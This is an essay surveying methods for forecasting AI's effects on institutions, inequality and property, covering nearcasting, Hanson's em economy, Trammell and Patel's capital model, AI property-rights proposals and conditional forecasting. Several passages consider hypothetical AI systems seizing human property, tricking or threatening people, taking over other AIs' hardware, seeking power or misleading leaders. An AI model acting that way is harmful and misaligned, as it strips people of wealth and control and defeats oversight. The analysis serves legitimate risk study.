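- Early choices are hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and early rules about AI might have similarly lasting effects.
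- Countries start from different institutions. The European Union has stronger employment protection than the United States, while China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate.
- People who feel that AI limits their freedom may resist it, though others may become attached to it.

These mechanisms make a single worldwide path less plausible. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent", but a country with strong unions might keep people in essential jobs long after another country had replaced them with AI. Supporters of the erosion argument would answer that competition will eventually hurt the slower country. Dafoe's conditions for technological competition suggest that whether it does depends on how exposed the country is to military and economic rivals.

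Many writers use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI progress becomes explosive. A "social singularity", Jedlička's new term, occurs when the expectation of that point becomes strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI. For instance, voters who feared an intelligence explosion might elect a government that banned the largest training runs and so prevented the explosion, making the forecast self-defeating.

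His criticism is strongest where it identifies missing possibilities. It gives less reason to expect a good outcome, and he doesn't claim otherwise. He accepts that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky, and that we would be studying only the survivors. He also thinks gradual erosion could continue for years before a sudden revolt, and that a government that crushed the revolt might emerge stronger. He gives no probabilities and doesn't explain how to turn his mechanisms into a forecast.

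His examples also show resistance more clearly than success. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect. The welfare state is a better example of adaptation. Carvalho credits it and universal suffrage with preventing industrialisation from ending in catastrophe. But he thinks governments built the welfare state to stave off socialist revolution, and building it took many decades. If workers had been unnecessary and revolts easy to suppress, those governments would have had less reason to act.

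Some people have already pushed back against AI by going on hunger strike against its development or trying to sabotage training data. Jedlička accepts that protests are still too small to halt AI's spread. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 achieved more. By withholding work that the studios still needed, the writers won contractual limits on how studios could use AI. Kulveit and colleagues could reasonably say that the strike supports both sides, since it shows that people can organise in time but also that their success depends on leverage AI may take away.

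## Predicting on the assumption that institutions continue

Forecasters can't follow every way AI might erode, capture or freeze institutions while also estimating its effects on wages, growth and wealth. Many therefore change the technology and hold most institutions fixed. This continuity assumption makes the problem much smaller. A forecaster who tracks six institutions, each of which either continues or breaks, has 64 combinations to consider, but only two if five of the institutions are held fixed.

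Assuming that institutions continue also lets forecasters use existing social science. Economists have measured how firms respond when machines become cheaper and how much more the rich save than the poor. They measured this under present property law, courts and taxes, so the results are a reasonable starting point if those institutions continue. Even then, the results may not hold wherever AI changes how people respond, a problem known as the Lucas critique.

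The resulting estimate covers only the case in which institutions continue, so readers shouldn't take it for the overall probability of the outcome.

### Nearcasting

Karnofsky proposed one version of the method in 2022, for people deciding how to prepare for transformative AI. He had found that many actions would help under one theory of AI's development but do harm under another. He suggested asking what to do if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's, and called this nearcasting. The name comes from nowcasting, in which election analysts estimate who would win a vote held today.

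Karnofsky's own nearcast follows an imaginary company called Magma. Its leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year, using the training methods of the day. They can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful rival overtaking them. AI already has many commercial uses, but it can't yet fully automate research, and the economy is growing by less than 30% a year. These assumptions let Karnofsky ask fairly narrow questions, such as which precautions Magma should take and when it should deploy the system.

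Karnofsky also had a reason to concentrate on this kind of world. The sooner transformative AI arrives, the less time institutions have to change beforehand and the less time anyone has to prepare. The assumption that institutions continue is therefore most accurate in the cases where advance planning is most urgent. This is a good reason to plan for those cases, but no reason to think they are likely. He pointed out that if transformative AI is a year away and little has changed, the transition must be extremely fast, and he expected reality to be slower.

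A nearcast also goes out of date. Karnofsky wrote his a few months before ChatGPT's release, when "a world like today's" meant one in which few people had used a chatbot for work. He hoped that repeating the exercise over the years would show which conclusions change with the date. Repetition can show only how stable the conclusions are, because nearcasters, unlike election analysts, don't regularly learn whether they were right.

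### Hanson's society of emulated minds

The economist Robin Hanson used the method much more ambitiously in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which describes a society of emulated minds, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made by scanning the brain and reproducing its connections on a fast machine. It thinks as that person does, but it can run faster or slower than a human brain, and its owner can copy it. Hanson assumed that ems would become cheap, perhaps within a century, and used well-established results from economics and other sciences to work out the consequences.

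His reasoning about wages is an example. Today, high wages can't quickly produce more workers. In an em economy, making another copy is worthwhile whenever that copy would earn more than it costs to run. Competition between copies then pushes nearly all wages down to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities, so most ems work most of the time. Factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, and the economy doubles every few weeks.

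Hanson kept some present institutions and changed others.

| Institution | In the em economy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market | Kept, with little regulation | Limiting copying worldwide would take strong surveillance |
| Cities | Kept, but larger and denser | Ems still gain from being close together |
| Property law | Kept, and easier to enforce | Surveillance and tiny identity tags help protect goods |
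| Family | Clans, made up of copies of one person, take over many of its functions | Ems trust their copies more than people trust relatives |
| One person, one vote | Votes weighted by running speed | Anyone could gain votes by making copies |
| City planning | Auctions allocate space and utilities | Auctions adapt faster when users' needs depend on each other |

He generally kept an institution if he thought it would survive competition and replaced it if he thought competitors would find something more efficient. The one institution he held fixed was therefore the competitive market, which he used to predict what would happen to the rest.

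Humans can't earn wages in this world, but those who own part of the em economy grow rich quickly. Hanson compared them to today's retirees, "who we rarely kill or steal from".

Bryan Caplan, another economist, praised the approach as "hard social science fiction" in Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, because Hanson tried to respect the known laws of social science as well as those of physics. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) credits Hanson with using the academic literature to give fairly ordinary answers to questions that scare most academics away.

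Caplan was much harsher about the results. In a 2016 Econlib post, he granted Hanson's assumptions about the technology but said the reasoning from them lacked rigour. He argued in another Econlib post that everything depends on which people become ems, and that no standard theory covers this. He expects owners to copy the most docile people and treat them as slaves, which he says would make at least 90% of Hanson's details wrong.

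Hanson answers that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. On his own figures, this is true only at the lower end of the wage range. If an em costs 1 to run and would earn 1.2 if free, an owner gains 0.2 by enslaving it, but if it would earn 4, the owner gains 3.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, reviewing the book for the Washington Monthly, couldn't tell whether Hanson's ems were free or enslaved. He also doubted that competition quickly leads institutions to the most efficient form. Firms do come to resemble each other, but he thinks politics and the habit of copying similar firms explain this at least as well as efficiency does. He contrasted the book with Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, in which the same technology produces vast hierarchies of exploited minds. A forecaster can't use economics alone to predict which of these societies to expect, because they differ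 in who can legally own a mind and who enforces the law.

In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) welcomed Hanson's use of social science but found some of the extrapolations strained. Hanson cited an article about Amazon's data centres to support a claim about the advantages of large em cities. Baum also suspected that Hanson featured auctions and prediction markets so heavily because he would like people to use them today. And he thought that ems, being so much smarter than humans and so keen on profit, would find ways to trick or threaten humans out of their wealth.

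Another problem with the comparison with retirees is how to measure time. Hanson inferred from past eras that the em era might last only a year or two, but a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed and experience two years as 2,000. If property law had a 1% chance of failing in each calendar year, it would have a 98% chance of surviving the era. If it had a 1% chance of failing in each year as ems experience it, its chance of surviving would be about one in 500 million. Hanson recognised that instability in em civilisation would limit how long humans survive, but readers who find the comparison with retirees reassuring are implicitly measuring the risk in calendar years.

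### What earlier AI does to the world that meets later AI

A forecaster who holds institutions fixed until the most powerful AI arrives ignores the effects of all the AI that comes before it. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) makes this objection. Early systems could change who holds power, what people think of AI and which tools they have, and so change how later systems affect society. It describes three possible paths:

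- **Silent intelligence explosion.** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence. Governments and other decision-making bodies are still much as they are now.
- **Turbocharged economy.** AI agents first speed up growth and research in many sectors. By the time AGI arrives, many people have lost their jobs and quite different groups may be in power.
- **Epistemics first.** AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Leaders may understand their situation far better than anyone can today, or their AI assistants may mislead them.

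Nearcasting suits only the silent intelligence explosion. Forethought thinks this path gets too much attention, partly because it is the easiest to picture. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, and current AI already seems close to being able to change society in important ways. The attention may still be justified if AI improves too fast for earlier versions to spread, or if preparation would make the most difference on this path because so few others would be preparing.

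An invented example shows how much the path matters. Suppose a legislature has a 95% chance of keeping its present powers until AGI arrives on the silent path, 70% on the economic path and 80% on the epistemic path. If the probabilities of the paths are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the overall chance is about 81%, whereas someone who considered only the silent path would estimate 95%.

The evidence up to October 2026 doesn't clearly favour one path. AI had spread steadily among firms, so its progress was visible, but few firms reported any effect on employment or productivity. A nearcaster could still fairly claim that the main economic institutions looked much as they had in 2022.

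The objection already applies to *The Age of Em*. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If ems arrive, they will probably enter an economy that other AI has already changed, so the wages and laws Hanson started from may no longer exist.

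### Capital in the 22nd Century

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, used the method to forecast who would own the wealth AI creates. They started from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until something like a large war brings it back down. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcast host, think this account of the past is wrong but that inequality will probably grow this way in the future.

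Their reason is that capital has needed workers to be productive. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less and workers become more valuable. This has limited how much capital accumulation alone could increase inequality. If robots can do the work, owners can keep adding machines without running short of workers, and the limit disappears.

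A standard economic model makes the difference precise:

capital income / labour income = *b* × (*K* / *L*)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)

*K*/*L* is capital per worker and *b* is a constant. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how strongly firms switch from workers to machines when machines become relatively cheaper. If capital starts with a third of all income and *σ* is 0.5, a tenfold rise in capital per worker cuts capital's share to about 5%. If *σ* is 2, the same rise increases capital's share to 61%, and a hundredfold rise increases it to 83%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour, at least in the United States, but they expect AI to change that.

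They then asked what this would do to inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth (corrected in January 2026 from 0.83). If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, each person's income would be proportional to their wealth, so the income Gini would rise to 0.75.

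In practice, people own very different assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing. Company shares contribute to an automated economy, but an ordinary house does not. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1%, so the Gini coefficient for shares is at least 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini for income might therefore settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

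They don't expect it to settle, because the rich will probably save more and earn more. If one family's wealth grows by 20% a year and another's by 15%, the ratio between their fortunes grows more than eightfold in 50 years. Large investors can also buy into private companies that small savers can't. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Wars, revolutions and wasteful heirs have broken up many fortunes. Trammell and Patel remark that if AI brings a more stable world, or lets the rich live indefinitely, those shocks could disappear. This would be a form of lock-in. Their forecast therefore depends on AI both leaving the law of ownership intact and removing the upheavals that used to interrupt it.

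Trammell and Patel think that only a steep, progressive tax on capital could prevent this, and that countries would need to cooperate on it because owners can invest elsewhere. If two countries start with equal capital and one raises its tax, owners can send all new investment to the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in around a decade. At a 100% return, this would take at most a year. The low-tax country might then grow too powerful for others to punish.

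Other economists can test this argument without questioning the institutions it assumes. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share could rise from 30% to perhaps 70%, but calls a share of 100% a knife-edge case. A share of 100% requires either that people have no advantage at any task, or that capital grows forever because its returns always cover both its loss of value and the 3% to 5% a year that savers want in return for waiting to spend. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year. At that rate, capital would have to earn about 33% to 35% a year, however much of it there was.

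Albrecht adds that as long as production still needs workers, taxing capital would hurt them by giving them fewer machines to work with. Economists know what data would help settle this disagreement, including estimates of *σ* and of how fast AI equipment loses value. They can argue this precisely because both sides assume that existing institutions will continue.

### The institutions behind the forecast

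Other critics think the institutions matter more than the elasticity. In *Dos Capital*, a post on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz lists what Trammell and Patel have to assume. Several of the assumptions are institutional:

- People, and not AI systems, own most of the capital.
- People keep control of their investments, even though AI systems reason far better than they do.
- The law protects private property indefinitely and on any scale.
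- Nobody redistributes much of the wealth.

Their proposed remedy also needs a government that can collect tax from the owners of capital. Mowshowitz calls it "basic math" that extreme inequality follows from the assumptions. But he finds the assumptions implausible in combination, and thinks that whether people survive and stay in control matters far more than how they divide their wealth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, objected to treating property rights under human law as laws of physics. Kulveit argued that people's share of capital would fall to zero along with their share of useful force, and that they would then lose control of the state. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, found it odd to assume that such capable AI would still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He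 thought it more realistic that people would lose control of it. He expected ideas about property to change considerably if AI instead brought abundance.

Trammell and Patel wrote that redistribution should become easier "as long as democracy lasts", and gave a reason it might. People whose work nobody needs may still have power if they can do serious damage, and AI could make dangerous weapons easier to obtain. If so, political power need not disappear along with wages. But power of this kind is a poor basis for secure property, because people who can threaten the rich can also take what the rich own. Kulveit doubts that such threats would work at all against advanced AI.

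Perhaps the most damaging criticism came from a reader of Mowshowitz's post, who argued that property rights depend on enough people having a stake in the existing order, and that extreme inequality destroys that stake. If so, the predicted inequality would weaken one of the premises behind the prediction. As inequality rises in the forecast, the forecaster would then have to lower the probability that property law survives, instead of choosing one figure at the start.

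Even a small, constant risk matters over long periods. A claim to property with a 1% chance of expropriation each year has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century.

| Yearly chance of expropriation | Claim lasts 20 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost nil |

Patel has suggested that the descendants of today's most patient AI investors could own galaxies. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. For a claim to have at least an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk of losing it could be no higher than about one in 3.6 million.

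A 1% risk each year of losing their shares would reduce investors' expected return from 20% a year to just under 19%, so they would go on buying shares much as before. High share prices are therefore weak evidence that the buyers' great-grandchildren will still own the shares.

Expropriation would also be more certain to change who is rich than how unequal society is. If a small group took over the AI companies, the heirs of today's investors would lose their fortunes, but the Gini coefficient might stay just as high. The prediction of extreme inequality could therefore still be right after some kinds of institutional break, even though the prediction that today's richest and most patient investors will be the winners would be wrong.

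### Would AIs respect human property?

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, offers a reason to think human property could last even after people have stopped being useful. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. His proposal is to let advanced AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own property. The argument runs as follows:

1. Owners feel secure because they expect everyone else to respect property too.
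2. If a powerful group takes everything from a weaker one, other owners fear they may be next, so they work and invest less.
3. AIs that owned property would lose from this, even if seizing human property were easy.
4. They would therefore leave human property alone.

Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, whose people and businesses own about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. He also cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and seized peasants' crops. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also in a civil war at the time, so expropriation can't account for all the damage.

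In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a related proposal based on trade. They argue that under present law people and AIs would each have reason to destroy the other first, and that letting AIs make contracts and own property would give both sides more to gain from peace. This requires AIs to want something from people, such as their work, and Salib and Goldstein accept that much depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on people keeping such an advantage, because the humans he describes could live entirely off their investments.

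In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan questioned the comparison with Alaska. He said that Alaskans work and that other Americans can easily imagine being in their position. AIs might adopt a rule that only those who produce something may own property, which would exclude people without threatening any working AI. Assadi replied that every AI model will eventually become obsolete, so the weaker ones would see what happened to people and expect the same to happen to them.

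Filan pointed out that this reply requires AI to keep improving. An AI might be so good that it never became obsolete, or it might be able to upgrade itself. Assadi answered that even such an AI would trade with weaker AIs, which might refuse to work on the same terms after an expropriation. But a powerful AI could take over the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of itself on them, which gives it a motive that the other 49 states don't have. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could deter this by threatening to destroy their own hardware. Neither claimed to know whether such threats would work.

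Filan also asked why a company would pay to build an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi suggested training AIs to hand over most of their earnings, or giving the company a claim to part of those earnings. Filan objected that if developers can make an AI give up its wages willingly, they can probably also make it leave people alone, in which case giving it property rights adds little. Assadi replied that the values of later AIs may drift from those of the first, and that property law could then protect people.

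Mowshowitz thinks AIs might agree to take human property while respecting each other's. He points out that dominant groups have often done this to wealthy but powerless minorities. Assadi thinks such an agreement is less likely if AIs differ greatly and join society gradually, working in organisations that include people. He concedes that a united and far more advanced society of AIs meeting humans suddenly would be more dangerous, and gives the British colonisation of Tasmania as the clearest historical case of total expropriation that benefited the people who carried it out. His argument depends on slow progress, and he puts the chance of a rapid explosion in AI software at 5% to 10%, much lower than many AI researchers would.

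Another limit of Assadi's mechanism is that it protects people best when they own little compared with the AIs. Suppose AIs own 90% of all wealth and people own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what they already have, their wealth grows by a ninth, and they lose on average if the seizure adds more than ten percentage points to their chance of later losing everything. If AIs own only 10%, seizure makes them ten times richer, and they lose on average only if it adds more than 90 points to that risk. The mechanism therefore gives some support to the idea that people could keep a modest income in an AI economy, but hardly any to the idea that human heirs could own nearly everything.

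### When the assumption decides the answer

The error from assuming that an institution will continue can't be larger than the probability that it ends within the forecast period, however much its end would change the chance of the outcome. If the institution has a 1% chance of ending each year, this error is at most about 5 percentage points for a forecast five years ahead, which is smaller than most forecasters' other errors. Over a century the maximum is 63 points. If AI raised the yearly risk to 5%, the maximum would be 23 points after five years.

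Assuming that institutions will continue is therefore a fair simplification for forecasts only a few years ahead, such as how many firms will use AI in 2028 or how much electricity data centres will need. It is also fair over longer periods for outcomes that depend little on the institution, such as the number of Germans over 80 in 2050. Even for long-range questions about wealth and power, the assumption is useful for comparing theories, as long as readers remember that the answer applies to only one possible future. Albrecht's dispute with Trammell and Patel is an example of this use.

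The assumption that institutions continue determines the forecast when the outcome is a legal or political fact, the period is long and AI acts directly on the institution. A forecast of who will own AI wealth in the 22nd century meets all three conditions. Trammell and Patel's economic argument gives good reason to expect capital's share of income to rise if machines replace workers within the next few decades. But the claim that the heirs of today's investors will receive that income in 2126 depends mainly on whether property law survives until then, and economic models of saving and investment can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

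## Asking conditional questions

A forecaster can avoid assuming that property law will last by answering a question twice, once on the condition that it lasts and once on the condition that it fails. Researchers have used conditional questions to study AI's effects on the American economy and the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

### How a conditional question works

Metaculus, a forecasting site, calls the condition the parent and the outcome the child. In an example from its *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the parent was whether the search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether Alphabet, Google's owner, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Users gave the child a 56% probability if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. The child can also be a number, such as an unemployment rate, but Metaculus requires the parent to be a yes-or-no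 question.

The condition, or parent question, needs a test, a date and someone to judge the result, so "if transformative AI arrives" is too vague. The parent should also resolve before the child, which is the question about the outcome. If the parent is that AI does half of all paid work in 2040 and the child is unemployment in 2040, the condition already implies part of the answer.

Only the branch that matches the parent's outcome receives a score. If Bing falls short of 5%, the forecast of 56% is void, since nobody can observe what Alphabet would have been worth otherwise. Voiding also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose someone gives the parent a 30% chance and the child a 50% chance if the parent happens. If organisers scored the child as "no" whenever the parent failed, the best answer would be 15%, the chance that both happen. If they void it instead,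 the expected Brier score is:

P(*A*) × E[(*p* − *O*)² | *A*]

Here *A* is the parent, *p* is the forecast and *O* is the child's outcome. The score is lowest when *p* equals P(*O* | *A*), in this case 50%.

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on conditional questions whose conditions are improbable. If a condition has a 5% chance of being met, about 19 out of 20 such forecasts will be void and never scored. A forecaster who is badly wrong about what very rapid AI progress would do to society can keep a good record as long as progress is slow.

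### "Given that AI arrives" and "because AI arrives"

A conditional probability is how likely something is once we learn that something else has happened, which may differ from what the second thing causes. Suppose a country's government is equally likely to be competent or weak, and a competent government makes the country more likely both to develop AI early and to stay calm.

| | Competent state | Weak state |
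|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of social calm with early AI | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of social calm without early AI | 80% | 40% |

Early AI lowers the chance of calm by ten percentage points under either government. But 75% of the cases with early AI are in competent states, so the chance of calm given early AI is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60%. Only a third of the cases without early AI are in competent states, so the chance of calm without early AI is about 53%. Someone who saw only these two figures might wrongly conclude that AI calms societies. If AI arrived early regardless of the government's competence, the chance of calm would be 50%, compared with 60% if it did not arrive early.

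The right figure depends on what it is used for. A charity planning for a world with early AI should put the probability of calm at 60%, and the total-probability formula uses this kind of conditional probability. A government deciding whether to speed up AI should compare 50% with 60%, because speeding up AI won't make the government competent.

Forecasters can get the causal figure by asking about competent and weak states separately, then averaging the answers, weighted by how common each kind of state is. This works only for common causes that someone has thought of. Forecasters also have to use competence as measured before AI arrives, because AI might weaken the government, and holding later competence fixed would hide that part of AI's effect.

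Causation can also run from instability to AI development. If governments facing unrest hurried to build AI for surveillance, the conditional probabilities would make AI look more destabilising than it was.

### Conditional and decision markets

Traders can bet on conditional questions. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a contract on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027, conditional on giving up the pseudonym. A buyer who pays 12 cents gets the money back if Dynomight stays pseudonymous. Otherwise, the contract pays $1 if Dynomight comes out against aspartame and nothing if not.

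Even if 12% is the right conditional probability, it doesn't measure how giving up the pseudonym would affect Dynomight's view of aspartame, so more traders wouldn't solve the problem. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight had earlier compared conditional markets to observational studies, in which researchers don't control who receives a treatment.

The criticism matters most for futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal that voters choose a measure of welfare and betting markets choose the policies expected to improve it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, describes an imaginary American election in which futarchy leads to the wrong choice for this reason. Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that conditioning prices on random decisions would solve the problem. If a lottery decides which countries adopt a policy, competent states are no more likely to adopt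 it than weak ones.

Traders in decision markets may also have a reason to lie. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of conditional markets, one for each possible action, and a rule that uses their forecasts to choose an action. After the choice, the organisers cancel all trades on the other actions, as *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) explains. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites work by Othman and Sandholm showing that in some of these markets a fully informed trader can profit by getting a worse action chosen.

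Suppose a trader knows that policy A has an 80% chance of success and policy B a 60% chance. The market forecast is correct for A but only 30% for B. Organisers will adopt the policy with the higher forecast and pay traders for reducing its squared error. Correcting only B's forecast earns the trader nothing, because the organisers adopt A and cancel the trades on B. The trader does better by also pushing A's forecast down to 50%. The organisers then adopt B, the worse policy, cancel the false forecast for A, and pay the trader an average of (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09 for correcting B.

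*Replication Markets* (2020) uses randomness to fix a related problem in forecasting whether other scientists could reproduce published results. Repeating every study would cost too much, so organisers might give each a 5% chance of being repeated and multiply the payoffs by 20 for those that are. Forecasters' average reward is then the same as if every study were repeated. In the policy example, the same method would give A and B each a small chance of adoption whatever the prices. A forecaster who lied about A would then lose 0.09 on average, which cancels the gain.

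A government could randomise small decisions about AI, such as which tax offices adopt a system first, but it will not randomise whether its country gets transformative AI. Randomising adoption across tax offices would give good evidence about how AI affects one office while the rest of the state stays the same, but much weaker evidence about what happens when every office, employer and court changes at once.

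### Conditional trees for AI risk

Organisers also have to decide which conditions to ask about. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier events that would most change people's estimates of a distant risk. Their ultimate question was whether AI would reduce the world's population to below 5,000 before 2100.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the risk. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would greatly raise their estimate. They chose the best suggestion, estimated the risk again assuming it had happened, and repeated the process for two later dates. Anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions could win $1,000.

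The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with exact rules for resolving them. One was about AI cutting people off from ordinary life. It would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

The value of an indicator depends on how likely it is and how far it would move a forecaster. McCaslin and colleagues measured a move from probability *p* to probability *q* by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

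*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

If *U* is the ultimate outcome and *c* the indicator, the expected value of learning whether *c* happens is:

P(*c*) × *D*[P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)] + P(not *c*) × *D*[P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*)]

They divided this by the value of learning the answer to the ultimate question. A score of 100% would mean that the indicator fully answered that question.

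One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance to the event in which AI cuts people off. If that event happened, the forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10%. These three numbers imply an estimate of (0.001 − 0.005 × 0.1) / 0.995, or about 0.05%, if it doesn't happen. The formula gives about 0.0020 for these figures. Its maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is 0.0079, so the indicator scores 25%.

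The table shows average scores for selected indicators.

| Indicator | Year | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the global response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, movement, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
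| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Spending on AI is high while signs of safety are poor | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both generally capable and apparently aligned with its developers' aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Charitable giving, honest government or democracy declines sharply | 2050 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Only eight superforecasters and 11 experts took part, and each expert answered just some of the questions. The two highest superforecaster averages each depended heavily on one person. Within each group, no difference between indicators was statistically significant. The evidence for the method as a whole is better, since the superforecasters found its questions for 2030 nine times as informative on average as popular questions from forecasting sites.

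Seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of four indicators. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%. It would rise to 6.21% if experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 and AI caused mass deaths without an effective response. The superforecasters thought this combination was 2.8% likely. If neither happened, their estimate would halve. The experts' estimate was about 17% and would rise to roughly 32% if AI cut many people off from ordinary life by 2030.

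According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics would change their minds after real demonstrations of dangerous AI, while worried forecasters gave more weight to research on alignment. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* notes that people who disagree also often reason with different basic concepts. Asking a sceptic dozens of questions framed in a worried expert's concepts may not reveal why the sceptic disagrees.

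### Economic forecasts at three levels of AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked conditional questions about the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Most of the 4,866 experts they invited did not take part, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI, though the researchers reweighted the economists' responses by experience and region.

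Participants forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050, first without any condition and then for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a useful assistant and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do nearly all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid.** AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

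A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people were at the time. The levels described what AI could do, so participants had to judge how widely firms would use it. On average, economists gave the slow level a 39% probability, the moderate level 47% and the rapid level 14%.

The table shows median forecasts for 2050, first unconditional and then conditional on rapid progress. The growth figures are yearly averages for 2045 to 2049.

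| Group | Economic growth | Adults working or seeking work | Wealth held by the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% → 3.5% | 58.3% → 55.0% | 75% → 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% → 5.3% | 60.0% → 54.0% | 75% → 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% → 4.0% | 58.2% → 54.6% | 74.5% → 75% |
| Public | 2.8% → 4.5% | 60.0% → 57.7% | 75% → 80% |

These changes are large but have precedents. The American economy grew by about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in the late 1930s. Nobody's median forecast came close to the 30% growth that some writers on AI consider possible. Karger and colleagues suggest that the historical data in the survey may have led forecasters to stay too close to past values.

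The forecasts are much more uncertain than the medians alone show. If AI progress is rapid, the economists' combined probability distribution gives about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from just under 45% to almost 65%.

#### What remains after fixing AI progress

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different rates of AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of each outcome *Y* according to the level of progress *S*:

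Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*])

The term E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] is the variance left once progress is known, and the other term is the variance that comes from not knowing it. The analysis then separated each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. This calculation combined the slow and moderate levels of progress.

| Economists' forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Adults working or seeking work, 2050 |
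|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome at a given level | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome at a given level | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the level | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the level | 0.3% | 0.2% |

About 98% of the economists' disagreement over growth in 2030 remained when they all assumed the same level of AI progress, as did more than 99% of their disagreement over work in 2050. Some of this remaining disagreement could still be about AI, because two people may have pictured different systems at the "rapid" level. Karger and colleagues accept this possibility but found little sign of it in participants' written reasons.

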